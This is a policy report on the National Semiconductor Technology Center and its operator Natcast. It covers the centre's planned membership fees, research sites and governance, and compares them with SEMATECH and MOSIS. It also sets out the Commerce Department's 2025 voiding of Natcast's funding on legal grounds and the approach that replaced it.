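DARPA and the National Science Foundation paid for many of the early academic designs, and MOSIS also sold places to companies. As federal support declined in the 1990s, fees became its main source of income, and it used some of them to keep making student designs for free. MOSIS had no fab of its own to maintain, so it could order fewer wafers if demand fell.

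MOSIS has produced chips from more than 50,000 designs. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley used it in the early 1980s to make experimental processors with simple instruction sets, and members of the Stanford team later founded the chip company MIPS Computer Systems. These well-known teams might have found a manufacturer without MOSIS, but for a class of students or a start-up with one untested design, the difference between $4,000 and $121,000 could easily decide whether it made a chip.

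The method suits only prototypes and small batches, since a company that wants a million chips needs wafers filled with its own design. Masks for the most advanced chips are also far more expensive. If 40 customers split a $20 million set, each still owes $500,000. MOSIS gives its customers access to established production methods rather than developing new ones, as SEMATECH and imec were set up to do.

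### Time to adjust, and who pays

None of these three facilities lost its public money without warning, so they show more about how a gradual withdrawal can work than about the damage a sudden cut would do. The risk of a sudden cut comes largely from commitments a facility cannot cancel quickly. Suppose a consortium spends $180 million a year, $120 million of it on salaries, leases and contracts it has already signed. If it suddenly loses $90 million a year, the $90 million left cannot cover those commitments, even if it stops everything else. If it has two years' notice and half of those commitments expire in that time, it can pay the other $60 million and have $30 million for new work.

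William Spencer, who ran SEMATECH for most of the 1990s, listed stable funding among the conditions for its success. In the National Academies' *A Lesson About Precompetitive Collaboration*, he stressed that the President's yearly budget had included SEMATECH's money, so it did not have to compete for funds within an agency. But SEMATECH also depended on its member companies, and multi-year commitments from New York did not keep the largest ones from leaving.

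Relying heavily on large paying members affects whom a facility serves, even if nobody intends to exclude small firms. Managers have a strong reason to choose research that suits a member paying $15 million over one paying $1 million, because they would lose far more money if the larger member left. SEMATECH had this problem even while it received federal money, but losing the subsidy removed one possible source of pressure to fix it.

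MOSIS avoided much of the problem because it could divide a wafer into cheap pieces and sell small customers exactly what they needed. They did not have to join a consortium, send engineers or persuade larger companies to support their projects. A research programme on a new lithography machine is much harder to divide, so small firms are more likely to need a government or a larger company to pay part of their share.

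## What was the National Semiconductor Technology Center meant to offer, and to whom?

Natcast planned to give companies, universities and research laboratories across the American chip industry access to production-grade chip tools. Members would pay a modest yearly fee, plus charges for what they used. By August 2025, when the Commerce Department cancelled its funding, Natcast had 200 members. Of its three planned research sites, only the one in Albany had moved much beyond planning.

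### What the law requires

The defence act for fiscal 2021 requires the Secretary of Commerce to establish the NSTC in collaboration with the Secretary of Defense, a provision that is now section 4656(c) of Title 15 of the U.S. Code. The CHIPS Act supplied the money in August 2022. According to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Advanced microelectronics research and development*, it also made growth of the chip workforce part of the centre's purpose, required the centre to put money into an investment fund as well as establish one, and allowed the Commerce Department to pay for construction.

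According to GAO, the law requires a public-private consortium that includes companies, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation. The centre must do research and build prototypes in line with a national strategy for chip research. Together with private partners, it must run a fund for start-ups and for joint work between start-ups, universities and established companies. It must also work with colleges, employers and other agencies to expand training.

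The $11 billion had to fund the NSTC as well as a programme on advanced packaging (connecting several chips closely in one casing), up to three manufacturing institutes, and measurement research at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that manages the money.

Congress said little about how to organise the centre and left open who would control it. *How to Make the NSTC a Moonshot Success* (2024), a report by the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, treats this vagueness as a chance for the department to plan ambitiously.

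### Between the university laboratory and the factory

A start-up can often test a new material or component in a university laboratory. But laboratory tools are more precise than those in a commercial fab, so an idea that works in the laboratory may fail in production. The start-up therefore also needs to test it on production-grade tools. According to Natcast's *Strategic Plan FY 2025-2027* (2024), access to these tools was hard to get in the United States because some facilities ran only complete production processes and couldn't accommodate experiments, while others could carry out only a few of the steps. Commercial fabs are also reluctant to accept new materials, such as silicon carbide, that might contaminate their production lines.

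Start-ups tend to run out of early funding at about this point, which investors call the valley of death. The Institute for Progress describes a start-up with 50 employees that spends $10 million in its first year and later $30 million to $40 million a year. The lead investor in a funding round usually provides $10 million to $20 million, and other investors about $5 million each. A $25 million round would last two and a half years at the first rate of spending, but only ten months at $30 million a year. Suppliers of design software also give young companies large discounts but charge much more once a company has raised a certain amount, so some start-ups can't afford to accept the investment they need.

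Private companies sometimes fill the gap. Applied Materials, the toolmaker, lent laboratory space and engineers to the start-up Adesto Technologies from Adesto's first large funding round until it went public. But Applied Materials wanted to improve its own tools, so a start-up whose idea was no use to a toolmaker was unlikely to get the same help. Silicon Catalyst, an incubator for chip start-ups, had accepted fewer than 10 percent of the more than 1,000 start-ups it had evaluated. Founders and investors told the Institute for Progress that the incubator lacked the resources to take many promising companies, though some of those it rejected were presumably weak.

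Investors also seem to prefer companies that do not need a fab. In one count of 1,343 chip start-ups with venture funding, 750 were design firms. Design firms would probably outnumber the others anyway because they are cheaper to start, but the count is consistent with the complaint that new manufacturing ideas are hard to fund.

### A new nonprofit

In April 2023, NIST (2023) announced that the Commerce Department expected a new, independent nonprofit with the "requisite neutrality" to operate the centre. The department appointed a committee of five to choose the nonprofit's trustees. Its members included John Hennessy, chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet; Jason Matheny, the president of RAND; and Don Rosenberg, formerly the top lawyer at the chip company Qualcomm. NIST promised in *CHIPS for America Announces Selection Committee for the Board of Trustees* that the committee would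 act independently of the department.

The committee picked seven trustees. They included the chair, Jim Plummer, a former dean of engineering at Stanford; Craig Barrett, a former chief executive of Intel; and Nicholas Donofrio, a retired IBM executive (Taylor 2023, *Board Picked for National Semiconductor Technology Center*). Unlike the company representatives on SEMATECH's board, the trustees were individual volunteers, and the members had no part in choosing them.

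In December 2023 the trustees announced a nonprofit called SemiUS, which they soon renamed Natcast, short for the National Center for the Advancement of Semiconductor Technology. Deirdre Hanford, a former chip industry executive, became its chief executive in February 2024. That month Natcast, the Commerce, Defense and Energy departments and the National Science Foundation signed the agreement that created the consortium.

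In a letter to its members, Natcast (2025) dates its long-term agreement with the Commerce Department to April 2024. NIST's *Department of Commerce Finalizes Long-Term Partnership with Natcast* announced the main award, up to $6.3 billion over ten years, on 16 January 2025, four days before President Trump took office. A separate $1.1 billion award for packaging brought the total to $7.4 billion.

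Natcast was much less independent of the government than of the chip companies. The Commerce Department approved its operating budget, held weekly, monthly and quarterly reviews, and had to agree before Natcast received money for major projects. Natcast described these controls in September 2025, when it had an obvious interest in showing that the department supervised it closely, but *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans* (Zhang, 2025) quotes former officials and trustees who confirm much of this. One former trustee thought the department's veto over every programme was excessive, while another source said officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations had thought the department's control too weak.

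### Members and their fees

Any organisation with a meaningful presence in the United States could apply to join, unless the government classed it as a foreign entity of concern. Eligible organisations included the American subsidiaries of foreign companies, which SEMATECH had at first excluded. Core members were organisations that did chip research or designed products that used chips. Affiliates, such as investors, labour unions and law firms, could attend events and use the training programmes but not the research facilities.

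Natcast's *Membership Pricing* (2024) set the fees for core members by type and size, with a discount of two-thirds in 2025 and one-third in 2026. A chip company with less than $10 million in sales would pay $1,600 in 2025 and $5,000 in 2027, while one with more than $50 billion would pay $990,000 and $3 million in those years. The fee depended on the sales of the ultimate parent company, so a large group could not join cheaply through a small subsidiary. Universities would pay $6,000 to $50,000 in 2027, and most affiliates $2,000 or $5,000.

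The table compares these fees with the dues that SEMATECH would have charged the same companies, without adjusting for inflation.

| Yearly chip sales | SEMATECH dues | NSTC fee, 2025 | NSTC fee, 2027 | 2027 fee as share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $1 million | $16,500 | $50,000 | 0.25% |
| $200 million | $2 million | $50,000 | $150,000 | 0.075% |
| $2 billion | $15 million | $165,000 | $500,000 | 0.025% |
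| $20 billion | $15 million | $330,000 | $1 million | 0.005% |

The NSTC's fees still took a larger share of a small company's sales than of a large one's. But a company with $20 million in sales would pay only a twentieth of SEMATECH's minimum, even at the full 2027 rate. The fees would have deterred few of the small chipmakers that SEMATECH's minimum had kept out.

The fees were low because federal money paid for nearly everything. If all 200 members had paid the highest fee for 2025, Natcast would have collected $198 million, less than a third of the $630 million a year that the main award would have averaged. The actual total was certainly far lower, since no university paid more than $16,500 that year. Unlike SEMATECH, which got half its budget from members, the NSTC could survive losing a large member but not losing its federal award.

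The basic membership fee was also only part of the cost. It let core members apply for research grants, attend events and seek a place on the advisory boards. Natcast's *Core Membership* (2024), a brochure for prospective members, lists services that would cost extra, including prototyping facilities, design tools, shared production runs and licences to the centre's inventions. A start-up that paid $1,600 to join might have needed many times that for a few weeks on the prototyping machines, so it is unclear from the membership fees alone whether small firms could have afforded the research they joined for.

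Natcast had more than 100 members by January 2025 and 200 by September, 11 months after it began accepting them. SEMATECH began with 14, but this comparison makes the NSTC look stronger than it was, because organisations risked little by paying a heavily discounted fee to join a programme that might later give out grants. Still, the NSTC attracted many kinds of organisation that SEMATECH did not include.

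### The three sites

The first site to take shape was the EUV Accelerator, at a research complex in Albany, New York. EUV machines are so expensive that Natcast chose to work with an organisation that already had them. Natcast awarded $825 million to NY Creates, the nonprofit that owns the complex. Members were to get access to standard EUV tools in 2025 and, in 2026, to a newer type whose optics collect light over a wider angle and can print finer patterns. GAO reported that by August 2025 NY Creates had chosen leaders, hired staff, found offices and begun to acquire equipment.

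The second, in Arizona, was a new building for prototyping and packaging, and it addressed the start-ups' problem most directly. It would run at least one complete, stable process for making standard chips on 300-millimetre wafers, the size that advanced commercial fabs use. A member could change one step, perhaps by using a new insulating material, and keep the rest the same. If 90 percent of the chips normally worked and only 60 percent did with the new material, the member would know which step had caused the drop. If the change worked, the member could show a commercial fab results from machines similar to the fab's own. Packaging equipment in the same building would let members connect the new chips to others and test the whole assembly.

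Natcast had announced only a preliminary award for the Arizona site, to a state agency working with Arizona State University. A source close to Natcast told Zhang that Natcast had already paid a large team to design the building. A university spokesperson compared the commitment to building a new national laboratory and said it depended on federal support.

The third site, in Sunnyvale, California, was to house Natcast's offices and research on chip design. Its most useful service for small firms would have been a secure cloud service called the Design Enablement Gateway. Members anywhere in the country would have been able to use it to rent design software, borrow example designs and data, and test a design on special computers before paying to make it. Natcast was to negotiate the terms with the software suppliers. By August 2025, Natcast had announced the site's location but had not opened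 it.

Natcast also planned a shared-wafer service like MOSIS. It intended to buy production from companies that had received CHIPS Act money for their fabs, and to seek processes that commercial shared-wafer services did not offer. Members could send researchers to work at the sites temporarily, much as SEMATECH's members had sent assignees to Austin. The training programme aimed to prepare more than 35,000 people for chip jobs over ten years, and had announced preliminary grants of $11.5 million to seven nonprofits.

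Some of these plans fell behind schedule. In September 2024, Natcast's brochure listed research grants as available immediately and member-funded projects as due in 2025. *Driving Collaboration and Innovation*, a later Natcast membership page, gives 2025 for the grants and 2026 for the projects. New institutions often miss their first dates, but the change of administration probably caused more of the delay. One of Zhang's sources said that from January 2025 the Commerce Department's leaders did not give the approvals Natcast needed for its research agenda, new grants, investment fund and three sites.

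### Who should set the agenda

Before Natcast had chosen any sites, chip companies and outside experts disagreed about how far established firms should shape the NSTC, including where it should be located. Large chipmakers favoured several specialised centres, many of them beside existing plants. Micron proposed a memory centre next to its own facilities in Boise, Idaho. Intel offered to set up a centre for lithography in advanced packaging, and TSMC wanted each centre to have its own speciality and fund itself.

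The Institute for Progress argued for a strong central campus, with other centres in a secondary role. It warned that a company with a shared laboratory next door could bargain for influence over it. The company might insist that the laboratory work on the company's existing priorities, or reserve some of the machine time for its own research. Academics, federal laboratories and design firms also tended to favour a central campus, because a new chip can require changes in materials, manufacturing and design at once, and separate centres might develop parts that did not fit together. Some design firms are very large, so the dispute was not simply between big companies and small ones.

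Under the chipmakers' plan, the NSTC could have started work sooner than on a new campus, because existing plants already had machines, clean rooms and experienced staff. A new campus might also have ended up underused, as SEMATECH's fab had. Natcast compromised by choosing one site at an established complex and two new ones. None of the three was inside a chipmaker's plant, though IBM and Samsung were partners at Albany.

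The Institute for Progress wanted the NSTC to work on problems that no company had enough reason to solve alone. One was replacing PFAS, a family of long-lasting chemicals that fabs use in many steps. A chipmaker that found a substitute would bear the cost and disruption, while its competitors and the public would share the benefit. Another was securing chips assembled from different companies' parts, because no one company can see every weakness in the finished product. The institute argued that if the centre merely subsidised research that companies already planned, Congress might replace it with a simpler tax credit when its funding ran out.

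The best argument for industry control was SEMATECH's record, which GAO credited mainly to the members' control and their stake in the results. An independent operator could spend years on good work that no chipmaker would adopt. The Institute for Progress based much of its report on interviews with start-up founders and investors, who would have gained from the programme it recommended. Intel and Micron would also have gained from the programme they recommended.

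But the argument is weaker for the NSTC, because its members paid so little. A company that puts $15 million a year into a consortium has a strong reason to stop wasteful projects, whereas one that pays $330,000 to influence the use of hundreds of millions of federal dollars has more reason to steer the money towards its own needs. Industry's knowledge was still valuable, but the centre could get much of it by asking companies for advice, without giving them the final decision.

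Natcast planned to set the consortium's research agenda itself, although its brochure described the consortium as "member-driven". A board of experts, drawn from the members and chaired by Natcast's head of research, would advise it. Members would gain more influence as a project advanced, because Natcast expected projects to go beyond the early stages only if members supported them with money, staff or equipment. This would have helped to weed out research that nobody wanted to use, but it could also have favoured projects that appealed to the members with the most to spend.

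The draft agenda looked closer to what the Institute for Progress wanted than to chipmakers' existing projects. Its three proposed subjects were energy use in AI, pollution from chipmaking (starting with PFAS) and the security of the chip supply chain. For AI, Natcast expected existing trends to improve energy efficiency 1,000-fold in ten years, and proposed aiming for 100,000-fold. Established companies wanted some of this work too. In June 2025 their trade association, the Semiconductor Industry Association, was still promoting the NSTC in *Semiconductor R&D Programs* (2025).

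The two sides also differed over rights to new inventions. Small companies are often reluctant to bring their technology into a consortium because it may be almost all they own, and a leak to a large competitor could ruin them. Large companies bring more and usually want rights in proportion. The Institute for Progress proposed that as many members as possible should have free, non-exclusive licences to what the centre developed in its first ten years, and that start-ups and universities should not have to contribute as much technology in return. Federal funding would make this possible, since members who had paid little would have less reason to resent free riders.

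To support this reasoning, the institute mistakenly says that SEMATECH failed because members stopped paying after it ended their two-year exclusive licence. Most members kept paying for years afterwards, and those that left early complained mainly about the research agenda. SEMATECH's experience therefore suggests that a consortium can share its results fairly widely and keep its members. Natcast had not settled its own policy on sharing results. It promised rules that would widen access to inventions while protecting companies' secrets, but its membership material listed the use of those inventions among the services that would cost extra.

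Nobody can say which side was right about the NSTC, because its sites barely operated and its research agenda was never approved. Natcast had planned to record how heavily members used each machine, how many members came, and how much time and money they saved. Those figures could have shown whether start-ups got a fair share of the tools or large companies booked most of the hours. They would also have shown whether usage fees stopped small members from using the tools even though they could afford the low membership fee.

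## Why did the Commerce Department cancel Natcast's funding in 2025?

The Commerce Department said it canceled the funding because the Biden administration had broken the law when it created Natcast. A 1945 statute bars federal agencies from setting up corporations to act for them unless Congress has specifically allowed it, and the department decided that Congress had not. Howard Lutnick, Commerce Secretary under President Trump, also called Natcast a "slush fund" for political allies.

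The legal argument was serious, but it probably does not fully explain the cancellation. The department's new leaders had delayed Natcast's work for months before they made that argument. In December 2025 they also ended another large chip research award, simply because it did not fit their priorities.

### From the award to the closure

The Commerce Department and Natcast had been working together for more than a year before the award of 16 January 2025, which Lutnick presented as a last-minute deal. GAO dates their agreements from November 2023 to January 2025, and the trade publication Manufacturing Dive describes a first agreement in 2023 that the department expanded over time.

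Some sources give the award as $6.3 billion because they leave out NIST's separate award for packaging. Lutnick cancelled both, so accounts of the cancellation usually give the total, $7.4 billion, which was the most the department could have paid.

Under the new administration, the department repeatedly delayed approvals that Natcast needed, according to *'Semiconductor slush fund'* (Mui, 2025), a Politico investigation that drew on interviews with more than 50 people. In August, for example, Natcast had been waiting weeks for permission to sign a property agreement for the Arizona site. The department still approved a final group of research contracts in late May and attended the opening ceremony in Albany in July.

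Natcast tried and failed several times to arrange a meeting with Lutnick. Shortly before the cancellation, it issued a memo explaining how its work supported the White House's AI plan. Two of Mui's sources recalled that early in the administration, officials had called Natcast's employees "progressives".

The fullest account of the legal case is the Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the Creation of Natcast Violates the Government Corporation Control Act* (2025). The office, part of the Justice Department, interprets the law for the rest of the executive branch. It told the Commerce Department orally on 20 August that Natcast's creation was unlawful, and issued a written opinion on 2 September.

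Lutnick (2025) declared the agreement void in a letter to Natcast's chief executive, Deirdre Hanford, on 25 August, before the written opinion was ready. He warned that Natcast would do any further work at its own risk. According to Mui, the letter was Lutnick's first direct communication with the organisation. NIST took over responsibility for the centre the same day.

On 4 September Natcast wrote to its members, defending its record and asking the department to use what they had built together. On 10 September its leaders told staff that layoffs would begin that week. Natcast had 110 employees, and Mui's sources estimated that more than 90 percent lost their jobs. GAO reports that Natcast laid off all its employees and stopped operating in September, although Zhang found in November that a few people were still winding up its affairs.

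### What the law forbids

Before 1945, federal agencies sometimes created corporations under state law to carry out government business. This made it hard for Congress to supervise the money and left federal work subject to state rules. Congress responded with the Government Corporation Control Act, whose current wording lets an agency "establish or acquire a corporation to act as an agency" only if a law specifically authorises it.

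Under this statute, an agency can still hire a private company or give it a grant, so the Commerce Department could probably have paid an existing nonprofit to run the NSTC. To find a violation, the Office of Legal Counsel had to conclude that Congress had not authorised Natcast, that the department had established it, and that it acted as an agency.

Congress had told the Commerce Secretary to establish the centre and operate it as a public-private consortium. It had also given the department broad power to make contracts, grants and other agreements, but had not mentioned a corporation. The office's strongest point was that the same legislation told the Energy Secretary to establish a nonprofit foundation, so Congress knew how to authorise one when it wanted to.

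Showing that the department had established Natcast was harder, because private individuals had filed the papers. The office looked at those individuals' ties to the department, the support the department gave them, and the department's influence on the founding documents. It found heavy involvement by the department in each case.

The department had chosen the selection committee, which then chose the trustees. One trustee had been a senior adviser to the previous Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, from mid-2022 through 2023. According to the department, this adviser had helped write the plan for the centre and choose the selection committee. The adviser also signed Natcast's articles of incorporation. The office did not name the adviser, but Lutnick identifies the signatory as Donna Dubinsky, a businesswoman.

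The department also gave the trustees a 249-page guidebook, dated 29 September 2023. It contained draft bylaws, more than a dozen internal policies, ready-to-file forms and advice from private lawyers the department had paid. The trustees incorporated Natcast in Delaware 20 days later, on 19 October, and their documents closely followed the drafts.

The office then considered whether Natcast acted as an agency. Natcast's certificate of incorporation gave its purpose as running the centre, a job Congress had assigned to the department. Nearly all of Natcast's money came from the government.

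Even the members' fees depended partly on the government, because some chipmakers had agreed to make reasonable efforts to take part in the NSTC in return for federal subsidies for their fabs. Daniel Goetzel, who spent more than a year planning the centre's investment fund, writes that TSMC, Micron and others had to become members under these deals. Natcast's 200 members are therefore weaker evidence of the centre's appeal than they seem, at least for the largest chipmakers.

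The evidence that the department controlled Natcast was mixed. The department reviewed Natcast's annual financial plans and could reject certain projects, but the office found no sign that it appointed the board or gave Natcast orders. The office argued that weak control could make the problem worse, even if it suggested that Natcast was not an agency. It said Congress had passed the 1945 law partly because it was worried about corporations spending federal money without supervision.

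In a footnote, the office added that strong control might raise a separate problem under the same statute, and that weak control might violate the Constitution by giving a private body too much government power. If that is right, no level of supervision would have made Natcast clearly lawful. The department would have needed to get permission from Congress or use an operator it had not created.

### The advice the Biden administration received

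The Office of Legal Counsel had informally advised the Biden administration that the plan complied with the statute, but warned that the question was close and the legal risk significant. It withdrew this advice in its 2025 opinion.

The earlier advice relied on a 2006 opinion about a trade dispute over Canadian lumber. As part of a settlement, Canada was to give money to a new foundation. The US Trade Representative would choose a bipartisan group of people outside government, who would choose the foundation's directors. The office thought the Trade Representative had probably not established the foundation, because the official's role ended with choosing the group and the directors could change the charter and bylaws freely.

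The plan for Natcast was very similar. The department chose a committee, the committee chose the trustees, and the trustees set up the corporation. The guidebook described its contents as recommendations only, and the trustees departed from them in places. The department had good reason to believe this structure was acceptable, since a published opinion and the office's own advice supported it.

In 2025 the office argued that its 2006 remarks about who had established the foundation were not binding. It had not needed to settle that question then, because the foundation was clearly not going to act as an agency. It also argued that an agency cannot avoid the law by having private individuals do what it may not do itself. Congress's auditors had reached a similar conclusion in 1998.

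The office also argued that a corporation exists from the moment its founders file the papers, so their freedom to change the bylaws later cannot show who created it. It reasoned that almost any corporation can amend its bylaws, and if that were enough to satisfy the law, no agency could ever violate the law by establishing a corporation.

Natcast was also harder to defend than the lumber foundation. In 2006 the Trade Representative planned to choose a group and then step back, but in 2023 the department supplied draft documents and legal advice, and one of its advisers became a founder. A lawyer could fully accept the 2006 opinion and still think the department had gone too far with Natcast.

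The reversal warrants caution, though. The office changed its position after a new administration took over, at the request of a department that wanted to end the agreement. It also acknowledged that it had sometimes described limits on an agency's role in founding a corporation as prudent rather than legally required. Its opinions guide the executive branch but do not bind the courts, and no court has ruled on Natcast.

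Former officials told Mui that the Biden administration had been slow because it took such care to follow the law, and one said its problem was following the law "too closely". This care did not protect Natcast. The guidebook's model policies on conflicts of interest and whistleblowers were meant to produce a well-run organisation, but the office used them as evidence that the department had created Natcast. If the trustees had hired their own lawyers and written their own bylaws, the case against Natcast would have been weaker.

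### From an unlawful corporation to a void agreement

Many government contracts let the government terminate for convenience, meaning it can end the contract without accusing the other side of failing to perform. Natcast's agreement had no such clause. According to Lutnick, the department could terminate it only for certain reasons and under certain procedures.

He avoided these limits by declaring the agreement void from the beginning (*ab initio*). A contract that was never valid does not need to be terminated, so the department did not have to show that Natcast had done anything wrong or follow the agreed procedures. He reasoned that the agreement only set the terms of an arrangement the law already prohibited. He also declared all of Natcast's other agreements with the department void.

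In its written opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel said only that creating Natcast unlawfully could affect the department's contracts "under certain circumstances", and it cited two court decisions that support different conclusions. In 1947 the Supreme Court held that the government did not have to honour a promise that its agent had no authority to make. In 1999 a federal appeals court declined to treat a defence contract as void even though officials had broken a spending law in making it, partly because the contractor had already finished the work.

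Natcast had done only a small part of its work, which supports the government's case. But if the department broke the law by creating Natcast, as Lutnick concluded, it is odd that most of the immediate harm fell on Natcast's staff and partners while the department kept the money.

The office gave little weight to any reliance on its earlier advice because, by the department's figures, Natcast had drawn only $50 million, or 0.7 percent of the $7.4 billion. It thought only Natcast had relied on the agreement, and that Natcast's leaders had known the risks because they had helped to create it. As evidence of their involvement, it cited Lutnick's letter, which he had written after receiving the office's oral advice.

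That account leaves out others who had made plans involving Natcast but had not written the guidebook or chosen the selection committee. NY Creates had already hired staff and begun to buy equipment for the Albany site. California had set aside $25 million to reimburse Natcast for building work in Sunnyvale, and members had paid fees.

A former official told Mui that the department had other ways to end the relationship and had chosen the most aggressive one. The consortium's founding agreement allowed the secretaries of commerce and defense to end the consortium together, and allowed the Commerce Department to replace an operator that neglected its duties. But the law required the consortium to exist, and replacing Natcast would have required evidence that it had failed.

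### The charge of favouritism

The Department of Commerce said in a press release that the Biden administration had filled Natcast with its own former officials. Natcast did have some ties to the administration. Besides Dubinsky, Natcast's general counsel, Jeremy Licht, had spent more than three years in senior legal jobs at the department under Biden, according to Manufacturing Dive.

But Lutnick's count of former Biden officials also included members of the Industrial Advisory Committee. Congress had required the department to create this committee to advise on chip research and to include people from industry on it. Hanford had served on it, but she had also worked for 36 years at Synopsys, which makes chip design software. The heads of Micron, IBM, AMD and Intel endorsed her appointment at Natcast. Natcast's head of research, Robert Chau, had spent more than 35 years at Intel, and its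 chief financial officer, Lauren Larson, had served under both George W. Bush and Barack Obama.

The department was inconsistent about how many of the trustees had held positions in the Biden administration or on its advisory committee. Lutnick wrote "many" in his letter, while the department wrote "a few" in its press release.

Lutnick's claim that Natcast did nothing but enrich Biden's allies has even less support. The trustees were unpaid. Natcast said an independent auditor had recently given it an unmodified opinion, meaning that the auditor found no significant errors in its accounts. Such an audit does not show that an organisation spent its money wisely, and Natcast's staff did receive salaries. But neither Lutnick nor the department identified any improper payment.

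Dubinsky's role is more troubling than the others' backgrounds. Because she helped choose the selection committee, it could hardly look independent of the department. This would have been a weakness even if she was the best person for the job. Goetzel draws a similar lesson from the closure, warning that when an administration gets too involved in governing and staffing an independent body, the next administration may treat those choices as political.

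### Independence and accountability

The Biden administration had wanted a separate operator for two main reasons. Raimondo said companies had to see the centre as independent and neutral, and industry leaders had asked for the same thing, according to the news site Work Shift. Officials also hoped to protect research that might take decades. A former member of the advisory committee told Zhang that Natcast's independence was supposed to shield it from swings in yearly government funding.

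Natcast's planners took imec as a model and expected Natcast to fund itself eventually. In the opinion article *Trump Killed an Effort to Secure Our Technological Future*, Dubinsky says the aim was to create a major national centre for chip research. Few companies would have joined such a long programme if they expected each new president to redesign it.

Lutnick objected that voters and their representatives had lost control of billions of dollars. He criticised the agreement's ten-year term, its limits on termination and its advance payments, which the department had to make every year and whenever Natcast reached certain milestones. He accused the Biden administration of trying to restrict future administrations.

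This was partly true, and it was the purpose of those terms. A nonprofit with almost no money of its own can't sign a long lease or order expensive machines unless it knows the government will pay. But only days before handing over power, the administration had also made it hard for its successor to change a very large programme. Congress had required the centre but had not chosen Natcast to run it or approved the limits on termination.

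The department still had more control than Lutnick suggested. Natcast sought its approval for the budget and major projects, and said it had submitted 119 milestones and other pieces of work since April 2024. The department also held up most of Natcast's plans by delaying approvals, which supports this account. But it had much less power to make Natcast pursue different goals, as a new administration would probably have wanted.

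GAO reports that the department recovered most of the money, even though it had paid in advance.

The terms therefore protected Natcast poorly. They made it hard to terminate the agreement, but they did not stop the department from withholding approvals until little could go ahead. Because Lutnick had no simple way to end the agreement, he had a reason to attack its validity. The terms also helped him argue that Natcast was unaccountable.

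A termination clause would probably not have saved Natcast either. In January 2025 the department awarded $285 million to the Semiconductor Research Corporation, a long-established nonprofit, for an institute on virtual models of chip production. It terminated that award for convenience in December 2025. Officials told GAO that the work did not fit the administration's priorities, and they gave a similar explanation for their new approach to the NSTC.

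In May 2025 Lutnick had also withdrawn $210 million from six regional technology hubs and invited them to apply again, according to Manufacturing Dive. These decisions suggest that the new leaders wanted to choose their own projects and that the 1945 law gave them a way to do so in Natcast's case. The legal argument could still be right, but Natcast might well have lost its funding even if it had been lawful.

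### Why nobody went to court

In its letter to members, Natcast did not challenge the legal finding and wrote only that the department had "a different view" of how to carry out this part of the law. Mui reports that Natcast gave in without a legal fight. It depended on the government for nearly all its money, and Lutnick had reserved the right to take legal action against it.

Members of both parties in Congress asked for explanations, including the Republican senators Ted Cruz and John Cornyn and Democrats on the House and Senate committees that oversee science and commerce. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, accused the administration of replacing expertise with political favouritism. A department official told Mui that the department had spoken to congressional staff and referred them to published material about its reasons, but several Democratic offices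 said it had not scheduled the briefings they had requested.

Arizona's attorney general considered a legal challenge, but as of early December 2026, there were no public reports that Arizona or anyone else had sued over the cancellation.

The chip companies had the most money to pay for a case, but many of them were still negotiating with the same department over larger subsidies. One person told Mui that the companies feared losing those subsidies if they spoke out. On the day of Lutnick's letter, his deputy, Paul Dabbar, met IBM, AMD, Micron and the industry's trade association, and assured them that the department would still spend Natcast's funding on chip research. Some companies saw an opportunity and soon began suggesting their own projects.

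The companies' silence is weak evidence of what they thought of Natcast, because a company that valued the centre could still have kept quiet if it valued its own subsidy more. Some had complained about Natcast's fees and felt it had not prepared well enough for a Trump administration, but it is unclear whether any wanted the department to close it.

### What the cancellation cost

GAO puts the direct cost at $64.1 million, which had gone to outside parties for expenses such as leases. This is less than 1 percent of the $7.4 billion, but about an eighth of the $506.8 million that GAO counts as spent across all the CHIPS research programmes, because the department had spent little on chip research by then.

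The $64.1 million figure is hard to reconcile with the $50 million that the department told the Office of Legal Counsel Natcast had drawn. If that much had already gone to outside parties and the department then recovered most of its payments, it must have paid out well over $50 million. The smaller figure may cover only the January agreement, or leave out some advance payments. If it was simply too low, the office had less reason to dismiss the harm to people who had relied on the agreement.

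GAO also estimates that the change of approach lost at least two years of planning. Before closing, Natcast posted a list of its assets and activities online, hoping others would continue the work.

All three planned research sites lost their federal funding. Albany had the best chance of continuing because New York State had committed $1 billion and the complex had lined up $9 billion from companies. Arizona State University had no comparable backing for its $1.1 billion facility, and Natcast stopped trying to secure the site.

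Smaller organisations had few ways to replace what they lost. Texas A&M University, for example, had a $1.2 million award, and the centre's start-up members could no longer expect cheaper design software or access to prototyping machines. An industry lobbyist told Mui that start-ups and research centres would suffer most.

Natcast had very little time to prepare for losing its funding, and it began laying off its staff about two weeks after Lutnick's letter. SEMATECH had about two years' warning before it gave up its subsidy, and it could still rely on money from its paying members.

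The department lost expertise as well. A former official told Zhang that almost all the staff who had overseen the NSTC there left in 2025, many of them before the cancellation. Another estimated that the department would need 200 to 300 people to carry out Natcast's plans itself.

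## What replaced Natcast, and does it still share infrastructure?

The Commerce Department replaced Natcast with an open call for proposals and now gives most of its new research awards to individual companies, usually in return for shares in them. It also runs the NSTC itself. The centre has a new charter and will have members, but the charter names no facility for them to share. A major shared laboratory did open in Albany in November 2026, funded by New York State and private companies.

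### An open call for proposals

In September 2025, within weeks of cancelling Natcast's award, NIST invited proposals for chip research, including work related to AI, quantum technology and biotechnology. NIST's current *Broad Agency Announcement* (2026) allows companies, nonprofits and universities to apply at any time until September 2029. Project budgets should be at least $10 million. Applicants do not have to share the cost, but the Commerce Department may require equity (shares in the company), warrants (rights to buy shares later at a set price), licences to inventions, or royalties. Zhang reports that NIST staff told applicants they would take a "more venture capital-style approach" and strongly recommended that every proposal offer taxpayers a financial return.

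An applicant first submits an outline. If officials think the project has technical merit and would help the economy or national security, they invite a detailed plan and budget. For a project with several phases, they commit money only to the first. Later payments depend on the company's performance, the money available and whether the work still fits the department's priorities. Unlike Natcast's agreement, as Lutnick described it, these terms do not bind future administrations, but a company could lose its later funding whenever the priorities change.

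In April 2026 the department amended the call so that it could invest in a company without paying for a particular research project. A company considered for such an investment describes its business, finances and owners. DLA Piper's *CHIPS R&D Office reshapes pathways for semiconductor R&D and investment* (2026), a law firm's guide for applicants, notes that applicants cannot choose between a research award and an investment. Officials decide after reading the outline.

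### A centre run by officials

The department released a new charter for the NSTC the same month. Under NIST's *Charter of the National Semiconductor Technology Center* (2026), NIST's chip research office administers the centre. Its members will be federal agencies, companies and other organisations that receive awards from that office, and anyone else the office invites. Natcast had let almost any organisation with a real presence in the United States apply for membership, and had charged a fee.

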